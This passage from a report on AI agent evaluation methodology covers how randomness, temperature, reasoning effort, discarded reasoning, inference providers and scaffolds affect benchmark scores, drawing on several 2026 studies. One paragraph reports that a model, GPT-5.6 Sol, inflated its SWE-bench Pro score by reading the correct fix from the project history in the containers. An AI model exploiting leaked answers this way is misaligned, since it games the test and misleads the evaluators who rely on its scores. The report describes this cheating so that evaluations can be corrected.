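*On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) describes two runs in which Qwen3-32B had to change a Django class so that programs could loop over its pages. Both runs began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. Then one continued with a plan to search for the class, and the other with a plan to check the source code. The first run searched a single file and later put the new code in the wrong place, which broke the file. The second searched a whole directory and solved the task. The difference in wording led to different first commands, but it may not have caused the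 failure by itself, since the runs could have diverged again later.

Both runs used a temperature of zero, which should make the output repeatable but doesn't guarantee it. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of addition can change the result. In standard double-precision arithmetic, $(10^{16} + 1) - 10^{16}$ gives 0, while $(10^{16} - 10^{16}) + 1$ gives 1. The order may vary with a server's hardware and the number of requests it is processing together. The effect on token scores is tiny, but it can change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks higher. Tools can also return different results, for instance when a command depends on timing.

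Setting the temperature to zero mostly delays the point at which two runs diverge. With the coding model DeepSWE-preview (distinct from the DeepSWE benchmark), two runs typically first differed at token 5 at the recommended temperature and at token 56 at temperature zero.

### How much scores vary between runs

Bjarnason and colleagues ran three open models in two scaffolds on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. They tested each model at temperature zero and at its developer's recommended temperature, and ran each of the 12 combinations ten times, for 60,000 trajectories in total. Within a combination, the gap between the best and worst runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points, and the standard deviation from 0.7 to 1.8 points. The standard deviation was no lower at temperature zero for any model or scaffold.

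These figures are smaller than the standard errors given at the start of this report, which also include variation from the choice of tasks. For an agent that solves 31.4% of 500 tasks, the formula gives a standard error of 2.1 points, but DeepSWE-preview's runs varied by only 1.0 point. The smaller figure is the right one for judging whether a gap in scores on these 500 tasks would persist in a rerun.

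With a typical standard deviation of 1.5 points, an evaluator needs about nine runs of each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 2 points, and 36 runs for a difference of 1 point. On 50 similar tasks instead of 500, the standard deviation would be about 4.7 points.

An agent's average score can be stable across runs even when its results on individual tasks vary widely. *AgentLens* (2026) ran GLM-5.1 five times on a coding benchmark, and its overall score had a standard deviation of only 0.94 on a 100-point scale. Yet 16 of the 32 test cases passed in some runs and failed in others. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a Qwen model scored 0.80 on an expense-claim task in one run and 0.10 in another. A single run is therefore poor evidence that an agent can or can't do a particular task.

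### Temperature and prompts

The same experiment is one of the better tests of how temperature affects agents. The table leaves out Qwen3-32B in nano-agent, the simpler of the two scaffolds.

| Model | Scaffold | Recommended temperature | Solved at that temperature (%) | Solved at zero (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE-preview | nano-agent | 1.0 | 31.4 | 20.4 |
| DeepSWE-preview | R2E-Gym | 1.0 | 34.4 | 19.2 |
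| Qwen3-32B | R2E-Gym | 0.6 | 23.9 | 22.3 |
| Devstral 2 | nano-agent | 0.2 | 63.5 | 63.8 |
| Devstral 2 | R2E-Gym | 0.2 | 34.9 | 35.4 |

At temperature zero, DeepSWE-preview lost 11 points in one scaffold and 15 in the other, far more than chance could explain. Bjarnason and colleagues conclude that random exploration helps this model solve problems. The model may instead get stuck in loops without sampling randomness, as Yao and colleagues suspected of PaLM in 2022, and the scores alone can't show which explanation is right.

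Devstral 2's scores hardly changed, but the temperatures compared were only 0.2 and zero, so the result doesn't show how the model would do at 1.0. Qwen3-32B's difference of 1.6 points is borderline. An evaluator who sets every model's temperature to zero for consistency could therefore put some models at a serious disadvantage without making the runs repeatable.

The evidence that prompts and temperature affect scores is weaker for single questions. Popular evaluation libraries run GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions, with different prompts and default temperatures from 0 to 1.0. Epoch AI varied both for gpt-oss at high reasoning effort. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, but the difference was not statistically significant, and repeated runs with unchanged settings varied by a similar amount. The standard error for a score of 77% on 198 questions is 3 points,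 so this test could have missed a real effect of a few points. It is also weak evidence about agents, whose prompts affect when they call tools and when they stop.

### Reasoning effort on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, published in October 2025, reports the broadest early comparison of effort levels. It covers 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web navigation, science and customer service, which cost about $40,000 in total. Most benchmarks had a scaffold built for them, and three also had a general-purpose one. The researchers logged every run and used language models to search the logs for faults. In one search, they found that the few-shot scaffold supplied with τ-bench contained examples from the benchmark, so they dropped those results.

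The team compared reasoning effort by running three Claude models (3.7 Sonnet, Sonnet 4 and Opus 4.1) with reasoning off and with high reasoning, and OpenAI's o4-mini at low and high effort. Accuracy was the same or lower with more reasoning in 21 of 36 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark.

The paper's abstract says that higher effort reduced accuracy in most runs, which is too strong because the count of 21 includes ties. If effort made no difference and each comparison were a coin toss, 21 or more would still occur about 20% of the time. Some benchmarks, such as τ-bench's airline set and CORE-Bench Hard, are also so small that chance alone could easily move a score by several points. The count shows that higher effort did not reliably help, but it is weak evidence that more reasoning reduces accuracy.

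Another possible explanation is that the "high" setting was too low to help the Claude models much. It limited them to 4,096 reasoning tokens, the default in the software the team used to call them. The four largest gains were all with o4-mini, on competitive programming, GAIA and CORE-Bench (in two scaffolds), and the four largest losses were all with Claude models, on τ-bench and CORE-Bench. This pattern fits the explanation, but a low limit doesn't explain why accuracy would fall. o4-mini also failed to improve in half of its 12 comparisons.

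### Reasoning effort in newer models

Sun and colleagues tested eight models from 2026. They used Terminus 2 for the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 and mini-SWE-agent for 44 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, with one run per task at each effort level. For five of the models, they also analysed published results from the DeepSWE benchmark, which cover 113 long coding tasks with four runs per task. The DeepSWE columns give the chance of solving a task within two tries, so they can't be compared with the other columns.

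| Model | Terminal-Bench, lowest effort (%) | Terminal-Bench, highest (%) | SWE-bench Pro, lowest (%) | SWE-bench Pro, highest (%) | DeepSWE, lowest (%) | DeepSWE, highest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 49.4 | 70.8 | 47.7 | 56.8 | 2.8 | 70.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.2 | 74.2 | 50.0 | 61.4 | 34.7 | 72.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 76.4 | 82.0 | 59.1 | 59.1 | 59.6 | 79.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.3 | 75.3 | 56.8 | 50.0 | 43.8 | 64.2 |
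| GLM-5.2 | 71.9 | 71.9 | 54.5 | 43.2 | 52.7 | 61.5 |
| Inkling | 31.5 | 37.1 | 25.0 | 54.5 | – | – |
| Kimi K3 | 77.5 | 73.0 | 54.5 | 70.5 | – | – |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 56.2 | 69.7 | 54.5 | 72.7 | – | – |

"Lowest" here means the lowest level with reasoning on, which for GLM-5.2 is already "high". The researchers skipped the "max" setting for the GPT-5.6 models and Claude Sonnet 5 because of its price, so for these models "highest" means the level below "max".

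On average, models scored about 8 points higher at the highest effort than at the lowest on both Terminal-Bench and SWE-bench Pro, but most of the individual gaps could be due to chance. The clearest exceptions are GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5 on Terminal-Bench and Inkling on SWE-bench Pro. The DeepSWE results are much stronger evidence, because there were more tasks and runs and all five models improved. Luna's rise from 2.8% to 70.6% is among the largest effects of any setting in this report, and it shows that a low-effort score can badly understate what a model can do on long tasks.

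Reasoning effort also changes how many steps an agent takes. On SWE-bench Pro tasks that GPT-5.6 Sol solved at every effort level, it averaged 14.7 model calls at low effort and 28.4 at the highest. Some of the gain from higher effort may therefore come from more testing and exploration rather than better thinking before each action.

More steps also make an agent more likely to hit a cost or time limit, so extra effort can lower its score. Sun and colleagues followed SWE-bench Pro's rule that a correct solution costing more than $5 counts as a failure, and Terminal-Bench has time limits.

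Some apparent gains from higher reasoning effort come from cheating. The original SWE-bench Pro containers include the project's history, which can contain the correct fix. GPT-5.6 Sol read that fix on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at the highest effort, and its score rose from 61.4% to 77.3% between those levels. When the researchers removed the history and restricted internet access, the model scored 59.1% at both levels. The table uses this corrected version.

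Turning reasoning off has less predictable effects. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 75.3% on Terminal-Bench without reasoning, as high as at its highest effort level and 18 points higher than at low effort. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 10 points lower without reasoning than at low effort. An agent without reasoning may also take more steps. On one set of tasks that Luna solved at every level, it made 5.4 calls per task at low effort and 21.5 with reasoning off, which cost over four times as much.

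Sun and colleagues stress that models fail some tasks at higher effort that they solve at lower effort. When GPT-5.6 Sol went from the second-highest to the highest effort level tested on Terminal-Bench, it solved five new tasks but failed eight it had solved before. These losses don't show that more reasoning makes particular tasks harder, because two runs at the same level would also solve slightly different tasks, and the researchers' check on DeepSWE found losses at rates comparable to chance.

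The gains from higher reasoning effort can level off. *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* (Zeng, Lu et al., 2026) tested Kimi K3 on four agent benchmarks. The model's success rate rose from 69.7% at low effort to 78.4% at high effort, but didn't measurably improve further at max.

A few results suggest real differences in how models respond to reasoning effort. *CaveBench* (2026), which tests physical reasoning from images without an agent loop, found that higher effort raised one model's score from 59.5% to 74.0% and lowered a Gemini model's from 15.5% to 8.0% on the same 200 questions. *Reveree* (2026) reports that an Opus model's score on reverse-engineering software fell from 0.517 to 0.483 to 0.448 as effort increased. Those scores match 15, 14 and 13 successes out of 29, so the whole decline may be only two fewer solved challenges.

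### When a model loses its earlier reasoning

A model has access to its earlier reasoning only if the scaffold includes it in the next call. Suppose a customer service agent reads the airline's policy, works out that a ticket can't be refunded but can be exchanged, and looks up other flights. If the scaffold drops the reasoning, the next call contains the policy, the ticket and a list of flights, but not the conclusion about refunds and exchanges. The model has to work that out again and may reach a different answer.

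Evaluators can accidentally discard a model's earlier reasoning through their choice of API, the interface through which a program sends requests to a model. OpenAI's Chat Completions format is convenient for comparing models because many companies support it, but the standard version has no way to send earlier reasoning back to the model. Epoch AI cites a 23-point difference on τ-bench between MiniMax's own API and Chat Completions. According to MiniMax's original announcement (2025), the benchmark was τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench, and the difference was between keeping and discarding the earlier reasoning of its M2 model.

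| Benchmark | Reasoning kept | Reasoning discarded | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 87 | 64 | 23 |
| BrowseComp | 44.0 | 31.4 | 12.6 |
| GAIA | 75.7 | 67.9 | 7.8 |
| xBench | 72.0 | 66.0 | 6.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 69.4 | 67.2 | 2.2 |

If the provider has extended the Chat Completions format, an evaluator can avoid the problem without switching to another format. MiniMax, for example, added a reasoning field to its version. The scaffold still has to send the reasoning back, and MiniMax found that many applications didn't, even with Anthropic's API, which supports doing so.

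MiniMax gives no margins of error, so the 2.2-point difference on SWE-bench Verified could be noise. But a smaller effect on coding would make sense, because a coding agent's progress is stored in the files it has edited. *When Can Agents Forget Their Reasoning?* (2026) tested this. In an office task, deleting all earlier reasoning lowered the score from 0.87 to 0.67, while keeping only the most recent reasoning preserved the full score. Once the agent had saved its code to disk, deleting the reasoning didn't change the score, though the model then wrote more than twice as much new reasoning.

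Other experiments found smaller benefits from keeping earlier reasoning than MiniMax's did. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) measured gains of about 2–5% for Qwen3 models on a tool-calling benchmark. In *Computation, Not Memory* (2026), small Qwen models broke far fewer rules when they reasoned before each action. Keeping the reasoning from earlier turns added less than a tenth of that benefit, though it helped more in longer episodes. *Can Large Language Models Extend Their Agentic Capabilities to Goal Pursuit* (2026) tested Qwen3.8-Flash on four kinds of conversation, such as bargaining and emotional support, and the model's average results were lower on three when it kept its reasoning.

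Zeng and colleagues measured how earlier reasoning affects individual actions by removing it from Kimi K3 trajectories and sampling the next action 16 times with and without it. The choice of action shifted detectably at 25.0% of steps on SWE-bench Verified and 37.9% on MCP-Atlas, a benchmark with many unfamiliar tools, compared with about 5% expected by chance. When they also deleted the reasoning for the current step before the model acted, its score on SWE-bench Verified fell from 89.0% to 73.0%. Deleting only repetition and padding, about 41% of the reasoning, left the score at 89.5%, which suggests that performance depends on the content of the reasoning rather than its length.

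### The service that runs the model

Several companies may offer the same open model, and an evaluator can reach them directly or through an aggregator such as OpenRouter. Epoch AI ran several open models through different providers on GPQA-Diamond, with four runs each, and GLM-4.6 on τ-bench's retail tasks. Scores differed between providers for every model. It found several causes:

- Some providers rejected requests because of rate limits, which cap how many requests a customer can send in a given time.
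- Some returned empty or truncated replies before the model had reached its output limit.
- Some enforced a lower output limit than they advertised. gpt-oss-120b needs more than 32,000 tokens for some GPQA-Diamond questions, and several providers don't allow that many.
- Amazon Bedrock didn't receive the reasoning-effort setting from OpenRouter, so gpt-oss-120b performed the same at low, medium and high.

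Epoch AI retried failed requests up to three times and counted those that still failed as wrong answers. It doesn't normally do this when it publishes scores, so the test exaggerates how much failed requests would affect a careful evaluation. Rate-limit errors are also easy to notice, and the affected requests are easy to rerun. If an effort setting is ignored, the problem is harder to catch because every reply looks normal, and an evaluator would wrongly conclude that reasoning effort makes no difference.

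Such faults can do more damage in agent evaluations than in single-question ones. If 1% of replies arrive truncated, they affect 1% of single questions but about 39% of trajectories with 50 calls. The damage depends on the scaffold, as it does with malformed tool calls.

An evaluator could rerun an experiment with identical settings and unknowingly test a different model. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* found that some providers replaced a model's weights without notice while keeping the same name. OpenRouter could also route requests to versions with different quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision to save memory.

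Provider faults affect newer models most. Epoch AI found that providers served GLM-4.6, then a recent release, noticeably worse than the more established Qwen3. Providers tend to fix such faults over time, but evaluators want results as soon as a model comes out. Evaluators can check a provider by trying to reproduce a score the developer has published. The developer's own API is a useful reference, but it often has weaker data-security guarantees, which is a problem for benchmarks with private questions.

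## How much of a score is due to the scaffold

Researchers who run several models in several scaffolds can divide the variation in scores between model and scaffold, but they can't divide a single score that way. If an agent solves 60% of a benchmark, crediting the model with 45 points and the scaffold with 15 makes no sense, because neither would solve anything alone.

Suppose model A solves 50% of the tasks in a simple scaffold and 60% in an elaborate one, while model B solves 60% and 70%. B is 10 points better in both scaffolds, and the elaborate scaffold adds 10 points to both models. Statisticians call such consistent differences main effects. Now suppose A's scores stay the same, but B solves 60% in the simple scaffold and 50% in the elaborate one. Both models average 55%, and so do both scaffolds, but B scores higher in the simple scaffold and A in the elaborate one. All of the variation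 comes from the interaction between model and scaffold.

Interactions between scaffold and model are a bigger problem for a leaderboard than the scaffold's main effect, because they can reverse the ranking. A main effect moves every model's score by the same amount, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

### Ranking models and ranking agents

*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) measured these effects on 22 agent benchmarks. Nine come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard, with 29,923 attempts by 54 models in 13 scaffolds, where a model run at two reasoning efforts counts as two models. The other 13 served mainly as a check and come from the Harbor Index, a small collection of hard tasks from many benchmarks.

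For each leaderboard benchmark, they modelled the probability $p$ that an agent solves a task as

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \beta + u_T + u_M + u_S + u_{TM} + u_{TS} + u_{MS}$$

The left side is the log-odds of success, which is 0 when $p$ is 50% and 1 when $p$ is about 73%. The constant $\beta$ sets the overall level. Each $u$ is the amount that a particular task ($T$), model ($M$), scaffold ($S$) or pairing of two of these adds to or subtracts from the log-odds. For example, $u_{TS}$ is positive when a scaffold suits a task unusually well. Fitting the equation estimates the variance $\sigma^2$ of each $u$ term.

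Reliability is the share of the variation that matters for a ranking and would persist with other tasks and scaffolds of the same kind. For a ranking of models on $n_T$ tasks in $n_S$ scaffolds, it is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_M}{\sigma^2_M + \sigma^2_{MS}/n_S + \sigma^2_{TM}/n_T + \sigma^2_e/(n_T n_S)}$$

where $\sigma^2_e$ is the remaining random variation. A reliability of 1 means that the ranking contains no error, and 0 means that it contains nothing else. The main effect of the scaffold doesn't appear, because it moves all models together.

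Suppose the variance between models is 4, the variance from the interaction of model and scaffold is also 4, and the task-related error is 0.4 with 100 tasks. With one scaffold, the reliability is

$$\frac{4}{4 + 4 + 0.4} = 0.48$$

Ten times as many tasks would cut the error to 0.04 and raise the reliability only to 0.50. Running the original 100 tasks in four scaffolds would cut the interaction term to 1 and raise the reliability to 4/5.4, or 0.74. That takes 400 runs per model instead of 1,000. (The example assumes that the error of 0.4 comes from models being better at some tasks than others, which extra scaffolds don't average out.)

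For someone buying a complete agent, the interaction between model and scaffold counts as signal, because a good match between the two is part of what the buyer wants to measure. If the scaffolds are equally good on average, the reliability in the example becomes 8/8.4, or 0.95, with the same data.

The nine real leaderboard benchmarks show the same contrast. Hardy and colleagues estimate a reliability of 0.935 to 0.994 for rankings of fixed model-scaffold pairs, but only 0.148 to 0.841 for rankings of the underlying models. Adding unlimited similar tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by at most 0.097. On Online-Mind2Web, a 300-task web browsing test with the lowest reliability, it would rise from 0.148 to only 0.153.

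Inter-scaffold reliability, an estimate of how well the model rankings from two scaffolds would agree, ranges from 0.151 on Online-Mind2Web to 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, which has only 45 tasks. The individual estimates are rough because each benchmark has only two or three scaffolds. For Online-Mind2Web, the 95% interval runs from 0.004 to 0.577.

Combining the nine benchmarks gives the most direct estimate of how much models and scaffolds each matter. On the log-odds scale, the standard deviation is 0.78 between models and 0.79 between scaffolds. An agent with a 50% chance of solving a task would have about a 69% chance with either a model or a scaffold one standard deviation better. But the interval for models runs from 0.52 to 1.07, while the one for scaffolds runs from 0.06 to 1.74. The data are therefore compatible with scaffolds having almost no effect on average, and also with their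 mattering much more than models.

This uncertainty arises because 11 of the 13 scaffolds appear on only one benchmark, which makes it hard to tell a good scaffold from an easy benchmark. The low reliabilities for models also depend on which models are compared. If they are close in ability, they are hard to rank even with an excellent benchmark.

Spreading the same total number of tasks over more benchmarks makes a model ranking more reliable, because a model's special strength on one benchmark then counts for less. The projected reliability rises from about 0.44 on one benchmark to 0.75 across all nine. About 14 tasks per benchmark would be enough for a reliability of 0.71 and would cost $8,144, compared with more than $47,000 for the full set.

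If the estimated model effects reflect something real, they should predict results on other benchmarks. Hardy and colleagues tested this on four other benchmarks using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for reversed ones. The model effects had an average τ of 0.79 with the outside rankings, so about 89% of model pairs were in the same order. Simple average scores had a τ of 0.46, or 73% of pairs. The model effects did better on all four benchmarks, but three of these had only six or seven models in common with the leaderboard, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

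### Accuracy at a given price

Gundlach, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Just a Wrapper?*, reached a stronger conclusion from the same leaderboard. Using 18 models, they regressed the log-odds of accuracy on price and benchmark, which together explained about half of the variation (adjusted R² = 0.519). Adding the scaffold to this regression improved the fit more than adding the model did.

However, the regression controls for price, and stronger models usually cost more, so it assigns part of their advantage to price. The result shows which choice gets more accuracy for the money, which matters to a buyer with a fixed budget, but it doesn't show that scaffolds have more effect on accuracy itself.

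The regression can also fit scaffolds more easily than models, because most scaffolds appear on only one benchmark. The estimate for SWE-agent, for example, has to fit only SWE-bench results, while a model's estimate has to fit its results on every benchmark where it ran. A single estimate will fit badly for a model that is excellent at coding but poor at browsing. Hardy and colleagues allowed for such differences and found no sign that scaffolds varied more than models, or the reverse.

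The data show more convincingly that changing the scaffold can have different effects across benchmarks and models. On ScienceAgentBench, a set of data-analysis tasks, every model was cheaper to run and more accurate with a specialised scaffold than with the leaderboard's general-purpose one. On GAIA, switching from the general-purpose scaffold to a specialised research agent helped some models and hurt others. Kendall's τ between the two rankings was 0.17, meaning that only about 58% of model pairs kept the same order. On SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark, the ranking stayed largely the same when the scaffold changed.

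In the most extreme cases, a specialised scaffold matched the baseline's accuracy for about a hundredth of the price. Gundlach and colleagues compare this with the usual fall in AI prices, about tenfold a year at constant performance. But nearly all their comparisons use one general-purpose scaffold as the baseline, and a better baseline would have reduced the possible savings. The specialised scaffolds may also be overfitted to their benchmarks.

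One of their results seems to contradict Hardy and colleagues. On CORE-Bench Hard, where Hardy's team found the best agreement between scaffolds, the rankings from Claude Code were negatively correlated with those from CORE-Agent, the scaffold written for that benchmark. The results probably differ because the Claude Code entries use Claude models, so this correlation rests on a few closely related models, while Hardy's estimate draws on 34 models and three scaffolds.

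### Equal scores on different tasks

A model can get the same score in two scaffolds but solve different tasks. In *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) studied this on CORE-Bench v1.1, a 39-task revision of CORE-Bench Hard without the faulty tasks and shortcuts they had found. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 82.1% (32 tasks) in both CORE-Agent and the open-source coding agent OpenCode, but in each scaffold it solved six tasks that it failed in the other. When Claude Code is also counted, every task was solved in at least one scaffold.

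Chance could produce much of this disagreement. If an agent had an 82% chance of solving each task, two runs in the same scaffold would disagree on about 11 of the 39. The number would probably be lower because real tasks differ in difficulty. Nadgir and colleagues can't estimate how much lower, since they repeated runs only with Codex. The perfect combined score also depends on having three tries per task and knowing afterwards which one succeeded.

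The trajectories are better evidence that the scaffolds changed the agents' behaviour. Across three models, CORE-Agent had 26 failures, and in 14 the agent calculated or reported the wrong quantity. None of OpenCode's 20 failures was of that kind. Its agents mostly ran out of time, gave up or failed to install the required software. With CORE-Agent, Opus 4.5 got 62% of its answers by looking at an image of a figure, compared with 3% with Claude Code.

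The same study contains a striking interaction:

| Model | CORE-Agent (%) | OpenCode (%) | Developer's own scaffold (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 82.1 | 82.1 | 89.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 | 82.1 | 92.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3 | 84.6 | 94.9 |

The three models score nearly the same with OpenCode, but with CORE-Agent, GPT-5.4 scores almost 49 points below Opus 4.6. Reasoning settings differed between some of these runs, but they are unlikely to explain GPT-5.4's low CORE-Agent score, because it scored between 92.3% and 97.4% with Codex at every effort level tested.

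One task shows how a scaffold's effect on the score can depend on the model. The agent had to rerun a machine-learning experiment, but CORE-Agent's set-up left the links to the data broken. GPT-5.4 searched the web for the paper's results and submitted a number from the wrong experiment. Opus 4.6 faced a similar fault in the same scaffold, repaired the links and solved the task.

With Opus 4.5, Claude Code was at least 36 points ahead of every other leaderboard entry on the original CORE-Bench Hard, but on the revised benchmark its lead over CORE-Agent is only three tasks. Faulty tasks, or later changes to CORE-Agent, probably caused much of the original difference.

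*ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison with an older model, using existing results from five open-source scaffolds that had run GPT-4o on the 300 tasks of SWE-bench Lite. The best scaffold solved 147 tasks, and the others solved between 102 and 119. In total, 184 tasks were solved by at least one scaffold, but only 52 were solved by all five.

GPT-4o solved 184 tasks across five scaffolds, 37 more than the 147 it solved with the best one. Hao and colleagues conclude that those 37 were within GPT-4o's reach, which is true in the sense that it solved each of them with another scaffold. A better scaffold wouldn't necessarily solve all 37, because using five scaffolds also gave the model five tries at each task. Five runs of the best scaffold would probably have solved more than 147 tasks too. Comparing the total from those runs with 184 would show how much the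 variety of scaffolds added.

### The Binding Constraint Thesis

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) makes the boldest claim about scaffolds. Its "Binding Constraint Thesis" is that, for long tasks and leading models of similar ability, changing the scaffold often moves scores at least as much as changing the model.

The theoretical argument that scaffolds affect scores is that a model can use only the information the scaffold includes in each call. A better model makes fewer mistakes, but it can't respond to an error message that the scaffold hides or an important fact that the scaffold drops from the context. Long tasks give this more chances to happen, and one uncorrected mistake can spoil everything that follows.

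In public results, changing the scaffold has sometimes moved scores more than changing the model. Six leading models scored between 41.0% and 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro in the same standard scaffold, a range of 4.9 points. Claude Opus 4.5 gained 9.5 points when run in Claude Code instead. On a 50-task subset of SWE-bench Verified, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 68% in SWE-agent and 34% in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's general-purpose scaffold, while GPT-5 scored 46% and 12%.

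The systems in public comparisons differ in many ways at once, so Zhang, Xu and colleagues also ran a controlled experiment. They tested three models in three scaffolds on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with two runs per combination. The minimal scaffold had no retries, checking or context compression. The improved scaffold added retries after failed tool calls, context compression and shorter tool descriptions. The full scaffold also checked each step, detected loops and could return to an earlier state.

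| Model | Minimal (%) | Improved (%) | Full (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 | 52.5 | 56.5 | 65.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 55.0 | 58.5 | 63.5 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 52.0 | 59.0 | 60.5 |

Each model scored between 8.5 and 13 points higher with the full scaffold than with the minimal one, while models using the same scaffold were never more than 5 points apart. The average variance was 18.48 across scaffolds and 2.37 across models, a ratio of 7.8. This is good evidence that scaffold features such as retries and checking can matter more than the choice among these three models.

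The ratio itself is much less informative, because the researchers chose models with similar scores on a public coding leaderboard. The run-to-run variation that Bjarnason and colleagues measured implies that an average of two runs on 100 tasks has a standard deviation of about 2.4 points. Three equally good models would show an average variance of about 3.7 by chance, which is more than the 2.37 observed. The experiment therefore can't distinguish the models, and the ratio could have come out very differently because its denominator is so small and noisy.

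The same problem affects the ranking reversals. Zhang, Xu and colleagues compared each pair of models across each pair of scaffolds and found that the order changed in six of nine cases. Six is the maximum, since at least two of the three scaffolds must put any two models in the same order. But if the models were equally good and their order were random, the expected number would be 4.5, so the reversals are weak evidence that particular scaffolds suit particular models.

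The thesis covers models of "comparable" ability, but the researchers acknowledge that they have no independent test of comparability. If "comparable" means similar benchmark scores, the variance between models is small by definition, and almost any real scaffold effect will exceed it.

They also argue that better models will still need elaborate scaffolds, and point out that Anthropic has redesigned parts of Claude Code over time instead of removing them. However, newer models reach high scores with mini-SWE-agent, a minimal scaffold, which suggests that elaborate scaffolds may not always be necessary.

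### Evidence that models matter more

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) describes Corral, a set of simulated research environments, and reaches almost the opposite conclusion. The study tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b in two scaffolds, ReAct and structured tool calling. It included more than 25,000 runs across eight areas, from molecular simulation to identifying unknown chemicals.

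One study used separate test questions to estimate models' knowledge and reasoning ability in each area, then fitted a statistical model to predict their success on research tasks. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the explained variance, environment and task scope for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%. In nearly every environment, scores also differed more between models than between scaffolds.

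The 41.4% is the share associated with reasoning scores that can differ from one area to another, so it partly reflects which models are strong in which fields. The paper's abstract isn't quite right to present it as the share due to the choice of model. The scaffold had no comparable set of scores.

The two scaffolds were also similar, running the same basic loop and differing mainly in how the model writes its actions. The 1.5% is therefore evidence that this difference matters little for these tasks. It doesn't measure the effect of a different set of tools, a verification step or better context management. Even the finding about action format may not hold elsewhere. When Zhang, Motaali and colleagues compared the same two formats on τ-bench, scores with ReAct were 20 to 27 points lower, though on only 15 tasks.

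The models, by contrast, differed widely in age and ability. The GPT-4o version dates from August 2024 and the Claude Sonnet 4.5 version from September 2025. In one area, the strongest model was more than five standard units of reasoning ability above the weakest.

A further experiment by Ríos-García and colleagues provides some evidence about the limits of scaffolding in general. They gave agents the opening steps of an earlier successful run, which is more help than an ordinary scaffold could provide. One or two steps improved results on routine work such as building a machine-learning model, but on tasks that required forming and testing hypotheses, agents improved only when given almost the whole solution.

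*MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) compared a much wider range of scaffolds, running five open models in five released agents (Claude Code, Codex, OpenClaw, Hermes and ZeroClaw) on 107 medical tasks. Every combination of model and scaffold attempted every task three times, for 8,025 runs, so the researchers could divide the variation in results without the statistical adjustments that the leaderboard data require. On average, the model accounted for 58% of the variation, the scaffold for 12%, their interaction for 12%, and differences between repeated runs for 18%.

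The split varied by type of task. For finding facts in long patient histories, the scaffold and its interaction with the model accounted for 40%. For complex data workflows, where agents rarely succeeded, scores varied more between repeated runs than between models. No scaffold was best overall. The leading scaffold was clearly ahead of the runner-up in only two of 20 combinations of model and task type, and in both it was Claude Code with gpt-oss-120b. On browser tasks, that pair averaged 26%, while the same model scored 3% or less in every other scaffold.

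Wang and colleagues also found that, on the two task types that require an answer, scaffolds usually differed more in how often the agent gave one than in how good the answers were. For eight of ten combinations of model and task type, average scores on the questions that every scaffold answered differed by only 2 to 6 points. Answer rates differed by as much as 54 points. With one model, ZeroClaw hit the one-hour limit in 50 of 96 runs on medical calculations. Much of a scaffold's effect on the score may therefore come from whether it gets the agent to finish.

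A small average effect can also hide larger effects on individual benchmarks. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) split the variation in models' safety scores by source. The interaction between scaffold and benchmark accounted for 1.5% of the variance, about three times as much as the scaffold's average effect. A scaffold that made models look safer on one benchmark could make them look less safe on another. The choice of benchmark accounted for the most variance. These percentages don't carry over to tests of ability because they come from safety scores.

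### Why the answer depends on who is included

These studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because they compared different things:

| Study | Models | Scaffolds | Which varied more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Xu and colleagues | Three with similar leaderboard scores | From minimal to full | Scaffolds, by far |
| Hardy and colleagues | 54 from one leaderboard | 13, mostly tied to one benchmark | Unclear |
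| Wang and colleagues | Five open models | Five released agents | Models |
| Ríos-García and colleagues | Three, up to 14 months apart | Two versions of a simple loop | Models, by far |

Models account for a larger share of the variance when the models in a study differ more, and the same is true of scaffolds. Suppose Zhang, Xu and colleagues had included a fourth model that scored 20 points below the average of the others in every scaffold. The average variance across models would have risen from 2.37 to about 77, and the ratio of scaffold variance to model variance would have fallen from 7.8 to about 0.2, even though the scaffolds would have been just as useful as before.

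The choice of scaffolds affects the ratio in the same way. Excluding the minimal scaffold, which few people would use for serious work, would have made the original ratio about 3.4.

On the medical study's patient-history tasks, the ratio of scaffold variance to model variance was 0.64 with all five models but 1.45 with only the three featured in the paper's main results. Removing ZeroClaw, the weakest scaffold for all three, lowers the second ratio to about 0.9. Whether scaffolds or models account for more of the variance therefore depends on which models and scaffolds are included.

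A percentage of variance therefore depends on which models and scaffolds were compared, and it is useful only if they resemble the ones being chosen between. This month's leading models are close competitors, so the scaffold could easily matter more when choosing among them. Models released years apart differ much more. With little more than a plain shell, GPT-4 Turbo solved 11% of SWE-bench Lite in 2024 and Claude Opus 5 solved 97% of SWE-bench Verified in 2026. The two task sets differ and newer models may have memorized some of the fixes, but no scaffold change described here has changed a single model's score by nearly as much.

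## Choosing a scaffold and reporting the result

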